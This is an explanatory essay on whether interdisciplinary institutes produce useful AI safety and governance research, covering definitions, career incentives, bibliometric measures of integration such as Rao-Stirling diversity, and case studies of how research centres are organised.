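# Do interdisciplinary institutes produce useful AI safety and governance research?

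## What interdisciplinary institutes are meant to do

An interdisciplinary institute is a standing research body that recruits researchers from several academic disciplines to work on shared problems. Universities have founded such institutes for decades, on subjects from climate to premature birth. More recently, universities and governments have founded them to study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), with staff who may include computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and security specialists. The founders hope these people will together produce work that none of them would have produced in a department of their own discipline.

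Research on AI risk goes under three names. AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues goals nobody intended. Much of it is technical. AI ethics research deals with how AI systems treat people, including questions of bias, privacy, labour and accountability. AI governance research studies the laws, standards and institutions through which societies control how AI is built and used. The three overlap, so a study of who is responsible for a chatbot's bad medical advice could belong to any of them.

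Every new AI model requires a decision about whether it is safe to release. Suppose the worry is that the model might help an amateur grow a dangerous pathogen. Computer scientists and statisticians have to measure how often the model gives usable instructions. Someone who knows how biological attacks fail has to judge whether those instructions remove a real obstacle or repeat what any good library holds. A lawyer has to establish what duties the developer owes and who is liable if the model causes harm. Someone also has to judge how much risk is acceptable, given whatever good the model does.

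These answers depend on one another. A hundred trials without a dangerous answer are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true rate as high as about 3 per cent. That is more than enough testing if the acceptable rate is one in ten, but if it is one in ten thousand, the testers need roughly 30,000 such trials. They cannot know how many to run until someone has settled the acceptable rate, and that person needs the biologist's estimate of what a single dangerous answer could lead to.

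### Kinds of work that cross disciplines

The release decision also illustrates the difference between "multidisciplinary" and "interdisciplinary", which people often use interchangeably. In multidisciplinary work, several disciplines study one theme in parallel, each with its own methods, and present their results side by side. A release report with separate chapters from the testers, the biologist and the lawyer would be multidisciplinary. Interdisciplinary work integrates concepts, methods or data, which means combining them so that the result depends on all the disciplines involved. The number of trials in the example is an integrated result because producing it required the statistician, the biologist and the person who set the threshold.

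Transdisciplinary work also involves people from outside academia. The glossary in the OECD policy paper *Addressing societal challenges using transdisciplinary research* (2020) requires researchers from unrelated disciplines and non-academic participants who help to create the new knowledge. For an AI release, the non-academic participants might be the developer's engineers or the officials who would have to enforce a rule. The US National Academies' report *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005) adds a more limited category, borrowing, in which one field uses another's tool. For example, biologists who use electron microscopes are not considered to be doing physics.

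Interdisciplinary work does not require anyone to master two disciplines. The historian Harvey Graff (2017), in *The Interdependence of Disciplinarity and Interdisciplinarity*, treats that requirement as a myth and wonders whether anyone can master even one, but he expects people to learn the basics of the fields they want to combine.

### How an institute differs from a department

The sociologist Jerry Jacobs (2013), in *Disciplines and Interdisciplinarity in Research Universities*, defines a discipline by its social organisation more than by its ideas. A discipline is at once a field of research, a department, an undergraduate subject and a doctoral degree, and these form a loop. Economics departments, for example, train economists and then hire people with economics degrees as professors. Demography lacks this loop. It has journals, textbooks and learned societies, but very few US universities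 have a demography department, so American demographers mostly look for posts in sociology.

An interdisciplinary institute is normally organised around a problem and does not award degrees. For its report, the National Academies committee collected information on about 100 interdisciplinary groups and centres. The small academic ones had fewer than ten people and loose management, and their members kept up research in their own disciplines. Directors of the large ones typically reported to the university's vice-president for research. Even when these centres had a say in hiring professors, the professors belonged to departments. National laboratories had structured management, missions set partly from above and definite end points. Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI systems, research their risks or coordinate such work, have more in common with the laboratories than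 with the university centres.

### The argument for institutes

The usual argument for interdisciplinary institutes is that some important problems span disciplines, but departments do not reward people for working on them jointly. Proponents conclude that universities and governments should set up shared institutes, which make joint work easier.

Some problems span disciplines. The National Academies give the example of the Antarctic ozone hole. Tracing it to chlorine and bromine compounds in commercial products took many scientific and technical fields, and the remedy also required economists and social scientists. But such problems support a weaker case for institutes than enthusiasts tend to make, because a problem can need several disciplines and still be divided into parts that each discipline can handle separately, as when an archaeological dig calls in a geologist for support. Graff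 complains that promoters call every attempt to solve a large social problem interdisciplinary, often to raise money, when much of the research under way is not. The case for an institute is good where the problem can't be divided this way, as with the number of trials above.

The claim about departments has more evidence behind it. The National Academies' *How Academic Institutions Can Facilitate Interdisciplinary Research*, a chapter of the same 2005 report, says that departments control hiring, tenure and promotion at most universities, and that professors often get credit only for what they do inside them. Joint projects also start slowly because people have to learn one another's language, and tenure deadlines don't allow for the delay. In the committee's surveys, 71 per cent of individual respondents and 90 per cent of provosts (universities' chief academic officers) believed that their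 institution put major impediments in the way of interdisciplinary research. The British Academy's *Crossing Paths* describes a similar situation in the UK, where universities, research councils and most leading journals are organised by discipline. It adds that many academics thought this was reinforced by the Research Excellence Framework, the periodic assessment that helps set universities' public funding.

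These are mostly opinions, and a survey about interdisciplinary research probably attracts people with a grievance. Hiring records are harder to dispute. In *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025) followed 32,977 people who took doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and then found tenure-track posts at US universities. They scored the diversity of each person's doctoral research from 0 to 1. After allowing for the rank of the doctoral university, the supervisor and other background, they found that a score 0.1 higher was associated with 10.5 per cent lower odds of a post at a top-5-per-cent university in the social sciences and 13.1 per cent lower odds in the life and earth sciences, with physics, engineering and biomedicine in between.

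Mathematics and computing were the exception. If the pattern holds, social scientists in AI institutes take a career risk that their computer science colleagues mostly avoid, though Zheng and colleagues did find a penalty in computing among graduates of the highest-ranked universities. The penalty also fell mainly on people seeking posts in the field of their own doctorate, while those who had moved to another field suffered little or no penalty. The sample included only people who had landed tenure-track jobs, so it can't be used to estimate how many interdisciplinary PhDs gave up.

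Other findings complicate the premise without overturning it. *Slow Convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024), a study of 154,021 people with biomedical doctorates, also points to career impediments. *Does interdisciplinarity pay off?* (Hindi, 2025) reports a University of Michigan study that linked success in publication to an interdisciplinary knowledge base, but not to an interdisciplinary topic. Journals apparently treat work that draws on two literatures differently from work that spans two subjects.

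The remaining claim is that a shared body makes joint work easier, which is plausible for individual researchers. *The Patterning of Collaborative Behavior and Knowledge Culminations in Interdisciplinary Research Centers* (Mäkinen, Evans and McFarland, 2019) draws on interviews with 53 scholars at three centres in one US university. A scientist at the biotechnology centre had joined because it had already dealt with "a lot of the hassle of interdisciplinarity", such as having to satisfy two tenure committees. This is one recruit's account, and the interviews did not include people whom the centre failed to attract. The benefit to the university as a whole is less obvious, because a new centre often means closing or shrinking something else, as the National Academies concede.

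### Jacobs's objection

Jacobs doubts that ideas need interdisciplinary institutes to move between disciplines, because they already do so when people read and cite one another. Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown, is now widely used in demography, cancer research and engineering. Education researchers take up ideas from psychology and sociology with hardly any delay. Even behavioural economics, the standard success story for crossing disciplines, owes much to two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who would not have qualified for a grant reserved for mixed teams. In a sample of papers from a behavioural economics journal, Jacobs found that 51 per cent had authors from more than one field while 71 per cent cited both economics and psychology, so counting only mixed teams would miss a good deal of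 the exchange between the fields.

Jacobs also thinks specialisation is inevitable. There were around 28,000 active peer-reviewed journals when he began his research, far more than anyone could follow. Building links between fields does not solve the problem because there are too many possible links. Twenty fields make 190 pairs (Jacobs prints 196 by mistake), and if each field has twenty specialties, there are 79,800 pairs of specialties. He argues that each interdisciplinary centre therefore becomes another niche, often narrower than the departments around it. Pennsylvania State University, for example, had 21 separate centres for research on homeland security. Jacobs (2017) repeats the criticism in *The Role of Disciplines in Interdisciplinary Exchange*, arguing that centres built around problems multiply quickly and leave behind many specialised units.

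Mäkinen and colleagues read Jacobs as holding that universities have little need to invest in interdisciplinary approaches and should promote specialised research instead. *Interdisciplinary Papers Supported by Disciplinary Grants Garner Deep and Broad Scientific Impact* (Park, Maity and colleagues, 2026) offers some recent support for that advice, since the finding in its title suggests that disciplinary grants can fund good interdisciplinary work. But Jacobs's own position on institutes is milder than Mäkinen and colleagues' summary suggests. In the 2013 paper, Jacobs writes that there "need be no debate" about research centres, which are flexible and easy to close. Jacobs's objection is to the proposal to rebuild degrees and departments on interdisciplinary lines.

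As Graff replies, a citation count records that one field mentioned another. It doesn't show which ideas passed between them or whether anyone changed their practice. Journals can also spread only ideas that already exist. In the release decision, a tester could read all the published biology and still not learn how much the model's instructions would help an amateur, because the model is new and nobody has worked that out. People from different fields have to make that judgement together, usually to a deadline, before it can spread.

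There is also some evidence that building institutes increases interdisciplinary research. Barringer, Leahey and colleagues (2021) measured the commitment of 158 US research universities to interdisciplinary work by analysing the names and descriptions of their centres and departments. Universities with more commitment in 2012–13 published more interdisciplinary articles two to three years later. They also won more grants from the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, but no more interdisciplinary awards from the National Science Foundation, which funds science in general. This evidence is only suggestive. The same team found that, at universities with medical schools, researchers who already worked across disciplines increased the university's commitment, so causation may run in both directions. An increase in interdisciplinary articles also doesn't show that the articles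 are valuable.

The objection therefore puts the burden of proof on AI institutes, but it does not defeat the case for them. An institute has to produce something that its members would not have managed by staying in their departments and reading one another's papers. It can easily fail to do this if it splits into silos, with lawyers, for example, working almost entirely with other lawyers.

### Three tests of usefulness

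Three separate tests determine whether an institute's work is useful: integration, quality and use. Work is integrated if the result depends on several disciplines at once. It is of good quality if it is sound and adds something, by the standards of the fields it draws on. It is used if someone outside the team relied on it to decide or do something.

Evaluators in other sciences already separate these to some extent. According to the National Academies, evaluators of a set of US tobacco research centres asked how well the collaboration went, whether other scientists recognised the publications as high in quality, and whether the research influenced health practice or policy. Dutch universities score quality and relevance separately, each on a five-point scale. To assess integration, the National Science Foundation's reviewers of engineering centres marked a centre down if its projects were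 isolated from one another and did not use each other's results.

Quality is hard to judge because disciplines disagree about it. A mathematician and a biologist may have to work hard to agree on what counts as a proof. Veronica Boix Mansilla and Howard Gardner interviewed interdisciplinary researchers for a Harvard study, which the National Academies summarise. Those researchers still checked their findings against established knowledge in the parent fields, often more than one. They also looked for a sensible balance between perspectives and for an advance in understanding. Institutions mostly judged the same researchers by indirect signs such as citations, patents and journal prestige.

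Work can pass one test and fail the others. Graff describes a common kind of bad scholarship in which scholars take conclusions from cognitive science or evolutionary biology and apply them to some distant question, with little concern for whether those conclusions were credible. The result may depend on two fields and be worthless in both. Survival analysis is good and constantly used, and would be even if statisticians had devised it without talking to anyone outside statistics.

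Two hypothetical examples from the release decision illustrate the remaining cases. Officials who need a safety test by next month might adopt the only questionnaire available, written by programmers who asked no one what an attacker would need to know. The questionnaire passes the test of use but fails the other two. In the second example, a team of statisticians, biologists and lawyers might correctly work out exactly how many trials the model needs, but publish the answer half a year after the company has released the model.

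## How integration between disciplines is measured

Interdisciplinary institutes publish more than anyone can read, so people who study them mostly use formulas that calculate how diverse a paper's mix of fields or topics is. A computer can do this for hundreds of thousands of papers, but a paper can draw on diverse fields without integrating them.

### Scoring a paper

Analysts usually measure integration by counting a paper's references in each discipline. The Web of Science database assigns every journal to one or more of about 250 subject categories, so a citation of an article in a statistics journal counts towards statistics. *Scientific tools and Innovation* (2026) uses a similar list of 252 subfields from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research.

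The alternative is to count the words in the paper itself. For *Do synthesis centers synthesize?*, Hackett, Leahey and colleagues (2021) ran a program over the titles, abstracts and keywords of nearly 400,000 articles, mainly from ecology, evolutionary biology and general science journals. The program groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates what share of each article belongs to each topic. The team had to set the number of topics. They tried 60, 200 and 250, preferred the results for 200, and kept the 152 of those topics that had a recognisable subject.

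The next step is to calculate each field's share of a paper's references, written pᵢ for field i. If 10 of the paper's 40 references are to law journals, law's share is 0.25.

The analyst also needs a distance, dᵢⱼ, between every two fields. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026), two fields are closer the more often the same papers cite both. Each field's citation pattern is recorded as a list of numbers, and the distance between two fields is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists, a measure of how well the lists line up. Identical patterns give a distance of 0, and patterns with nothing in common give 1. If the analyst recalculates distances every year, a paper that joins two fields will score lower once citing them together becomes common.

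With shares and distances in hand, the analyst can describe the mixture in three ways:

- **Variety** is the number of fields or topics in the paper.
- **Evenness** is how equally the paper divides among them. The usual measure is normalised Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln n, where n is the number of topics. It equals 1 when all shares are equal and approaches 0 as one topic takes over.
- **Disparity** is how far apart the topics are. The simplest version is the average distance between all pairs of different topics.

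Rao-Stirling diversity combines all three in one number:

Σᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

The sum includes every ordered pair of fields, so it counts both computing with philosophy and philosophy with computing. A field paired with itself adds nothing, because its distance from itself is zero. The score is the average distance between the fields of two references picked at random, with the first put back before the second is picked.

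### Three invented papers

Suppose that computing is at distance 0.8 from philosophy but only 0.3 from statistics, and that each of three papers cites two fields.

| Paper | Shares | Distance | Variety | Evenness | Rao-Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: computing, a little philosophy | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.144 |
| B: computing and statistics | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.15 |
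| C: computing and philosophy | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

For paper A, each ordered pair contributes 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.072, so the two pairs add up to 0.144. Paper B gets 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, and paper C gets 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4. Counting each pair only once halves these numbers but keeps the papers in the same order.

Papers A and B have almost the same score, although A draws a little on a distant field and B draws equally on two closely related ones. Changes in a score's components can therefore cancel out, so Hackett and colleagues also reported the components separately when they compared synthesis centres with other research.

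Paper C scores far higher than the others, but Rao-Stirling diversity measures only the mix of disciplines, not whether anyone integrated them. Paper C would still score 0.4 if programmers had written its first half, philosophers had written its second half, and the two groups had never met, because the formula doesn't depend on how the halves relate to each other. If the groups had published their halves as separate papers, each would have scored zero, and simply joining the two papers would have raised the score to 0.4.

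In *Diversity and Network Coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity*, Rafols and Meyer proposed measuring network coherence as well as diversity. Network coherence is how strongly the items in a set of publications are connected to one another. In *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures*, Wang and Schneider (2018) tested a version that counts citation links between cited works from different fields. If the philosophy works paper C cites have no citation links to the computing works it cites, its coherence will be low.

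Coherence is of limited help because other people made those links. Paper C could have low coherence because it contains two unrelated pieces of work, or because it is the first to connect two literatures. If its coherence is high, somebody else could have connected them years ago. Coherence also may not add much information to Rao-Stirling diversity, since it had a correlation of 0.82 with one version of that measure in Wang and Schneider's data (a correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none).

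### References, authors and text

Reference-based scores rest on the assumption that a paper uses knowledge from the fields it cites. In *A look behind metrics for knowledge integration*, Chi and Glänzel (2025) checked this by examining individual papers that cited very distant fields. One paper, on working out the original length of an ancient scroll, cited literature on religion and on the physical chemistry of imaging. Its disparity was high, but the papers that cited it were almost entirely from religion, and Chi and Glänzel doubt that it integrated the two fields. They warn that references generally exaggerate links to the fields that supply methods and instruments.

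Later citations are only indirect evidence of integration. If the reconstruction could not have worked without new imaging chemistry, it integrated chemistry even if chemists ignored it. If it used a standard scanner, it was closer to biologists' use of electron microscopes, which the National Academies count as borrowing. Someone has to read the paper to tell which case applies.

Another approach is to look at the fields of a paper's authors. Italy is well suited to this because every professor there must register in exactly one of 370 fields. *A comparison of two approaches for measuring interdisciplinary research output* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Zhang, 2018) compared authors' fields with the reference lists of 43,667 Italian publications. It scored the reference lists with a rescaled version of Rao-Stirling diversity, in which the minimum score is 1, for a paper citing a single field. The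 two approaches agreed on average, with mean scores of 2.95 for solo papers, 3.32 for papers by several authors from one field, and 3.86 for papers by authors from different fields.

Measures based on authors' fields and measures based on reference lists often give different results for individual papers. In the collection studied by Abramo and colleagues, the three papers with the most diverse reference lists each had a single author. A physicist's paper on Voronoi tessellations, the patterns of cells that form around scattered points, had the highest score, 18.8, and cited work in 31 subject categories. Abramo and colleagues found it hard to explain why a few solo papers scored higher than every paper by a mixed team. Perhaps Voronoi patterns turn up in many sciences and the paper cites examples from each, which would raise its score even if it used none of their results. About 5 per cent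 of the papers with authors from different fields cited only one category.

A score based on authors' disciplines gives every solo paper zero, so it misses people who have learned a second field. It is also hard to calculate outside Italy and Norway, the only countries Abramo and colleagues know of that classify their academics in this way. University departments are a poor substitute because they can contain people from several disciplines. *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications* (2025) instead calculates how each author's earlier publications divide among 19 broad topics, then measures how widely the team's profiles are spread. Even a perfect record of expertise would not show what each person did, since the lawyer on a team of ten may have written one paragraph. Co-authorship is better suited to finding out whether two communities work together at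 all.

Text-based scores are closer to what a paper is about, but most use only the title and abstract, which are written partly to attract readers. An author can add a sentence about "implications for governance" without having read any law, and an abstract may not mention a borrowed method on which the whole result depends. The scores also depend on how many topics the program is set to find. With 60 topics, it may treat as one subject what it would split into several with 250.

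### Whether the scores agree

*Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025), the University of Michigan study mentioned in the previous section, scored how interdisciplinary 128,950 manuscripts were, once from their titles and abstracts and once from their references. The manuscripts had been submitted to 62 physics and technology journals and included those the journals rejected. The two scores were moderately correlated (0.56), but manuscripts one standard deviation higher on the reference score were 0.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted, while those one standard deviation higher on the text score were 1.2 points less likely. These differences are small and may not be causal. Still, a researcher who used only the reference score could have concluded that journals favor interdisciplinary work, and one who used only the text score could have concluded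 that they penalize it.

Liu and Rong (2026), in *Beyond citation-based metrics*, found even less agreement, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.35 between their text-based scores and Rao-Stirling scores across 121,194 papers. They used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of 384 numbers, so that abstracts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then averaged the lists within each of 19 disciplines and scored every paper on its average similarity to the other 18 disciplines. The Rao-Stirling scores used distances from the same language model, which should if anything have increased the agreement.

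Liu and Rong present their score as a direct measure of integration, but it barely rises when a paper becomes much more similar to one other discipline. If a computing paper's similarity to philosophy rises by 0.5 and its other similarities stay the same, its score rises by only 0.5/18, or about 0.03. A vaguely worded abstract that slightly resembles every discipline could score higher. Like the older measures, the score also can't distinguish an argument that combines two disciplines from two separate arguments placed side by side.

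Two versions of the same formula can give very different results. Wang and Schneider applied 23 measures to 224 Web of Science categories, using articles from 2010. They calculated Rao-Stirling diversity with two common definitions of distance, one that compares the whole citation patterns of two categories and one that counts the citations between them. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.18. Under the second definition, most distances were between 0.95 and 1, so the formula hardly distinguished near fields from far ones. Nanoscience, which most people consider highly interdisciplinary, ranked 3rd on one of the 23 measures and 209th on another.

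They also compared averaging the scores of individual papers with pooling all the papers' references into one list and scoring that. With the same distances, mathematics ranked 221st of 224 by averaging and 79th by pooling. If half of an institute's papers cite only computing and half cite only philosophy, with equal numbers of references, every paper scores zero and so does the average, but the pooled score is 0.4, the same as paper C's. Pooling can therefore make an institute look highly interdisciplinary even when none of its papers combine disciplines, so anyone quoting a score for an institute should say which method they used.

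Wang and Schneider conclude that policy studies should stop using these measures. *‘Measuring’ interdisciplinarity* (Rafols, 2021) describes two reports that the UK research councils commissioned in 2015 to compare countries. One found that China and Brazil were more interdisciplinary than the UK or the US, which Rafols attributes to unusual citation habits. The other, Digital Science's *Interdisciplinary Research*, found that the choice of data, method and indicator could produce seriously inconsistent results for the same disciplines and countries.

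Rafols helped develop several of these measures and now thinks a universal indicator is impossible, but that indicators can still be useful for a specific purpose. This seems more reasonable than a ban. Wang and Schneider compared whole journal categories, so their results are weaker evidence of how well the scores rank individual papers. A score such as 0.4 means very little on its own, but if an evaluator applies the same method to two similar groups of papers and one group scores higher under several definitions of distance, its mix of fields is probably more diverse.

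### Whether scientists agree with the scores

Two scores can agree and both be wrong, so it is useful to compare them with the judgement of people who know the work. Ávila-Robinson, Mejia and Sengoku (2021) made this comparison in *Are bibliometric measures consistent with scientists' perceptions?* and knew of no earlier study that had done so. They used 1,078 papers from a Japanese centre that combines cell biology with materials science. The heads of the centre's research groups had rated their own papers from 0 (not interdisciplinary) to 3 (highly interdisciplinary) as part of a yearly evaluation, and an internal panel had reviewed the ratings.

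The standard reference-based scores had rank correlations of at least 0.53 with one another, but only 0.20 to 0.27 with the scientists' ratings. A measure the team designed for this centre correlated slightly better with the ratings, at 0.32. It mapped keywords by how often they occurred together, then measured the distance between a paper's cell-related and materials-related keywords. This supports Rafols's preference for local measures, though the correlation is still low.

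The ratings are not a perfect standard either. The scientists were rating their own work for the managers of a centre whose mission was interdisciplinary research, so they had a reason to be generous. They do not seem to have inflated their scores much, since they gave 341 of the papers a zero. But they may also have had different ideas of what "interdisciplinary" meant, and if so, no formula could have matched their ratings closely.

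Newer work has not settled the matter. Chi and Glänzel discuss only five papers. *Measuring Research Convergence in Interdisciplinary Teams Using Large Language Models* (2026) adds human evaluation to language models and network analysis, but covers a single team working on water insecurity. In a better test, independent readers from the relevant fields would judge whether each of several hundred papers combines the disciplines, without seeing the scores.

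### What an expert reader can add

A reader can follow the argument, which no score does. Four questions are particularly useful for a report from an AI institute:

- Does the conclusion fail if one discipline's part is removed?
- Did one discipline's findings make another change a method, an assumption or a number?
- Could the authors have taken the contribution ready-made from a textbook or a supplier?
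- Do the disciplines mean the same thing by the terms they share, such as "risk"?

The main test of integration is the removal question, which asks whether the rest of the work would suffer without one discipline's contribution. In the release decision, the number of trials would have no basis without the biologist's estimate of the harm. Paper C is less integrated, because its computing half would be just as good without the philosophy.

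This question can overstate or understate integration, so the others are needed. Almost any experiment fails without statistics, but running a routine significance test does not make a chemist interdisciplinary. The third question rules out such cases. Integration can be understated when a report supports one conclusion with independent evidence from computer science, law and economics. The conclusion would survive the loss of any one of them, but a good reader would notice that it was less certain.

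The right test also depends on the purpose of the work. In the Harvard interviews that the National Academies summarise, researchers judged practical work by whether the solution was viable, and models of complex phenomena by their simplicity and predictive power. The test depends on the institute's age too. The National Science Foundation's reviewers expected projects at an engineering centre to be "becoming interdependent" in its first three years and interdependent after that. It would be unfair to fail a one-year-old AI institute because its lawyers and programmers have not yet changed each other's thinking.

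Expert reading is slow, and few people can judge both the machine learning and the law in the same report, so an evaluator will often need two readers who talk to each other. The scores can help them decide what to read. Chi and Glänzel, for example, used their scores to pick out papers with extreme disparity, which they then examined. Papers chosen this way are unusual, so an evaluator judging a whole institute should also read a random sample of its papers.

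## How a centre's organisation brings disciplines together or keeps them apart

Expert readers can judge whether a centre's papers combine disciplines, but its founders also need to know what makes such papers likely. Research on existing centres suggests that it matters what problem the founders choose, whom they recruit, where people meet, who leads the projects and how large the groups are. Most of this research consists of interviews, surveys and correlations, so it can suggest how centres go wrong more easily than it can prove what would fix them.

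### Three centres at one university

Mäkinen and colleagues spent two years observing three centres at the same US university, which they call the Biotech Center, the Environmental Center and the Premature Birth Center. They interviewed 19 people at each of the first two and 15 at the third.

The Biotech Center grew out of a 1990s movement among professors who thought biology needed other disciplines. Its directors recruited biologists, doctors, bioengineers and biostatisticians who had already worked across fields. The Environmental Center dates from the early 2000s and contains seven smaller programmes, with members from law, education and economics as well as geology and marine ecology. A medical school and a non-profit foundation set up the Premature Birth Center at about the same time. Its much narrower aim was to understand premature birth and make it rarer, and its members ranged from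 obstetricians and geneticists to social demographers.

The three centres ended up working in very different ways:

| | Biotech | Environmental | Premature Birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' interest in the mission | High | High | Low |
| Where members met | Open laboratories and a coffee shop | Mostly outside work | Scheduled meetings |
| Who combined the disciplines | Students and postdocs | Professors | The directors |
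| Typical result | A product | A new way of framing a problem | Papers assembled from separate findings |

These differences suggest explanations but can't confirm them. Mäkinen and colleagues interviewed only active members, some of whom the directors had recommended, so the study leaves out people who had left in frustration. The university already had a reputation for supporting interdisciplinary work. The interviews record what members believed had helped them, and nobody compared the quantity or quality of the centres' work. The centres also differed in several respects. The Biotech Center's disciplines were more closely related than the Environmental Center's, and teamwork was already normal in the biosciences, so its members might have collaborated well even in a worse building.

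### The problem and the people

Many centres have a theme but no agreed problem. Diana Rhoten, then a programme director at the US Social Science Research Council, described the consequences in a 2004 essay for the council, drawing on her team's study of interdisciplinary centres. The centres had themes such as "global climate change" or "sustainable resources". An engineer, a physicist and a policy analyst would call themselves co-investigators on a project, but each did a separate piece of it almost alone. This is multidisciplinary work in the terms used earlier, and Rhoten thought many centres were little more than loose networks of people looking for something in common.

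Rhoten put more of the blame on how centres chose people than on a lack of money or willingness. The National Science Foundation had asked Congress for $765 million for interdisciplinary priority areas in 2004, and the researchers she surveyed said they spent about half their working time on their centre's activities. But applicants for funding typically drew up a long list of affiliates and disciplines before they knew what each person would do, and the centre then kept those people for years. She recommended starting with a specific problem, product or project and choosing researchers for what they could contribute to it. A concrete target gives people something to work on together, even if each discipline understands it differently.

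Likewise in AI, a philosopher and a statistician could both study "the risks of advanced AI" for a decade without needing each other's expertise, but they would need it if their institute asked how many trials a model needs before release.

The Premature Birth Center does not fit this advice well. It had a specific problem, and its directors recruited people whose skills might help to solve it, but many of the recruits had never studied premature birth and did not see how their work related to it. One doctor told Mäkinen and colleagues that he lost interest in a project because the other researchers had no experience of the clinical problem and did not seem to think his knowledge of it was important. Some scientists and doctors left the centre and returned to specialised research. At the Environmental Center, by contrast, 11 of the 19 interviewees had worked on environmental questions before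 they joined, and four more had moved towards them from basic science.

Rhoten also wanted researchers to be deeply committed to the problem, and this can conflict with choosing them for their skills. The narrower the problem, the fewer experts will already care about it. An AI institute that needs an epidemiologist or a specialist in insurance law will probably have to recruit someone who has never worked on AI, and that person may not find its question interesting.

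The directors of the Premature Birth Center tried to interest recruits in premature birth. They wanted to teach everyone the basics, but one director admitted that they did not know what recruits needed to learn, because their backgrounds varied so much. Another looked for ways to present the problem as similar to one in a recruit's own field. At least one scientist became interested after finding that the group was discussing issues he had already thought about. This suggests that centres could also let recruits help choose the question.

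Choosing a direction together takes time. Aarhus University in Denmark funded five centres from 2012 to 2016, each spanning at least two of its faculties, then asked three outside experts to review the approach. Some directors told the reviewers that they had spent the first one or two years working out a direction. They had not been able to carry over the unspent money. The reviewers suggested first paying for networks, meetings and workshops, then letting the most promising networks compete to become centres. The reviewers visited for only two days and relied heavily on what the centres' leaders told them, but directors have little reason to exaggerate how long they took to get started.

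### Where people meet

More than half of the people interviewed at the Biotech Center said its building had changed how they dealt with other scientists. Professors had offices in the middle of open laboratories, and each laboratory adjoined others. Half of the interviewees described the coffee shop as a good place to start a collaboration. One doubted that his projects with doctors would exist if he had not kept running into them there.

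The Environmental Center's building also had a coffee shop, but members did not mention it as a meeting place. The laboratories were in the basement, away from the offices, and researchers had separate locked rooms along corridors so long that they rarely met by chance. The planners had grouped people by subject, such as oceans or fresh water, instead of by discipline, yet one member still felt that half the people in the building were "in a totally different universe".

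Members of the Environmental Center collaborated anyway because many of them were friends. The founders had worked together before the centre existed, and some members had dinner together and became godparents to one another's children. A university can't arrange such friendships. Mäkinen and colleagues also wonder whether newcomers will be able to join a network that depends on old ones.

A shared building therefore seems to help only if people's daily routes cross, and even then it won't suit everyone. The scientist who praised the open laboratories most warmly added that some people hated them.

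Evidence from elsewhere also favours meeting in person. In Rhoten's survey, conducted before video calls became routine, 71 per cent of researchers said they shared information and created knowledge mainly face to face, and 77 per cent preferred informal conversations to formal meetings. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), a review of research on scientific teams, cites a study by Gibbs and colleagues (2024) of more than 48,000 IT professionals at a firm in India. When these employees moved from the office to their homes, they submitted as many ideas for innovations as before, but the average quality fell. When they later split their time between home and office, they submitted fewer ideas. IT professionals at one company are a poor proxy for lawyers and computer scientists in an institute, but they may have lost the kind of unplanned conversations that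 the Biotech Center's members valued.

### How four research areas became silos

The Premature Birth Center had no building, so its members met on a schedule. The directors had divided them into four areas of inquiry based on type of method, and each area met monthly. The directors expected people to mix within and between areas. But one director said the areas "became their own siloes", and the first projects mostly stayed inside the laboratories of individual lead researchers.

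The funder's expectations were part of the reason, along with the meetings. The funder wanted to see continuous progress, and each laboratory could publish most quickly by doing the kind of study it already knew how to do. Half of the scientists interviewed said that they had changed their subject but that their projects still looked like their earlier disciplinary work. One director understood the temptation, since familiar studies produce publications, which look like success.

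The directors responded by planning to replace the four areas with two larger groups. One would work with data on computers and the other with human specimens in the laboratory, and many people would link the two. Teams would then form around particular questions. Mäkinen and colleagues do not report whether this worked. The plan still separated people by method, so it could have left two isolated groups instead of four if the people meant to link them were too busy to do so.

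An AI institute could easily repeat the mistake of separating disciplines. If it has a technical team, a legal team and an ethics team, each with its own weekly meeting and publication targets, staff have little reason to work with people on other teams. Organising teams around questions, such as whether a particular model could help an amateur grow a pathogen, would give staff from different disciplines a reason to work together.

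### Who does the combining

At the Biotech Center, graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary posts after a doctorate) did much of the work of combining disciplines. The centre encouraged them to work in several laboratories, especially ones outside their own fields, and they often led the resulting papers. One student began with a biology project and simplified it until the paper looked like physics. Another worked in the laboratory of his supervisor's collaborator and took a course the collaborator taught. The two professors later shared three students and started a company, and their work turned a table-top microscope costing about $500,000 into a device that folds in the hand.

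Students suit this role because they are still learning and can spend months in somebody else's laboratory. One professor observed that in an ordinary collaboration, people stay in their own groups and meet weekly or monthly to discuss how to combine their results. The Biotech Center's students learned skills from several fields, so one person could see how the parts fitted together.

Students and postdocs also take most of the career risk. A postdoc in Rhoten's study suspected that joining a centre had been "a little bit of career suicide", and the hiring records that Zheng and colleagues analysed suggest this fear is reasonable in several fields. Universities can also make the arrangement difficult. At Aarhus University, doctoral students could not register with two graduate schools, and supervision across faculties caused problems.

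At the Environmental Center, professors combined the disciplines. In 14 of the 19 interviews, they described projects that depended on colleagues from several disciplines, each contributing a part of work that usually nobody could have done alone. A hydrologist said that one project had advanced hydrology only trivially but had been useful to a soil chemist. This could be close to one discipline borrowing from another. But half of the interviewees said that collaboration had changed how they understood environmental problems, and one said that working with economists and policy specialists had affected which problems he chose to study. These answers are better evidence of integration than a list of authors from different departments, though they are self-reported.

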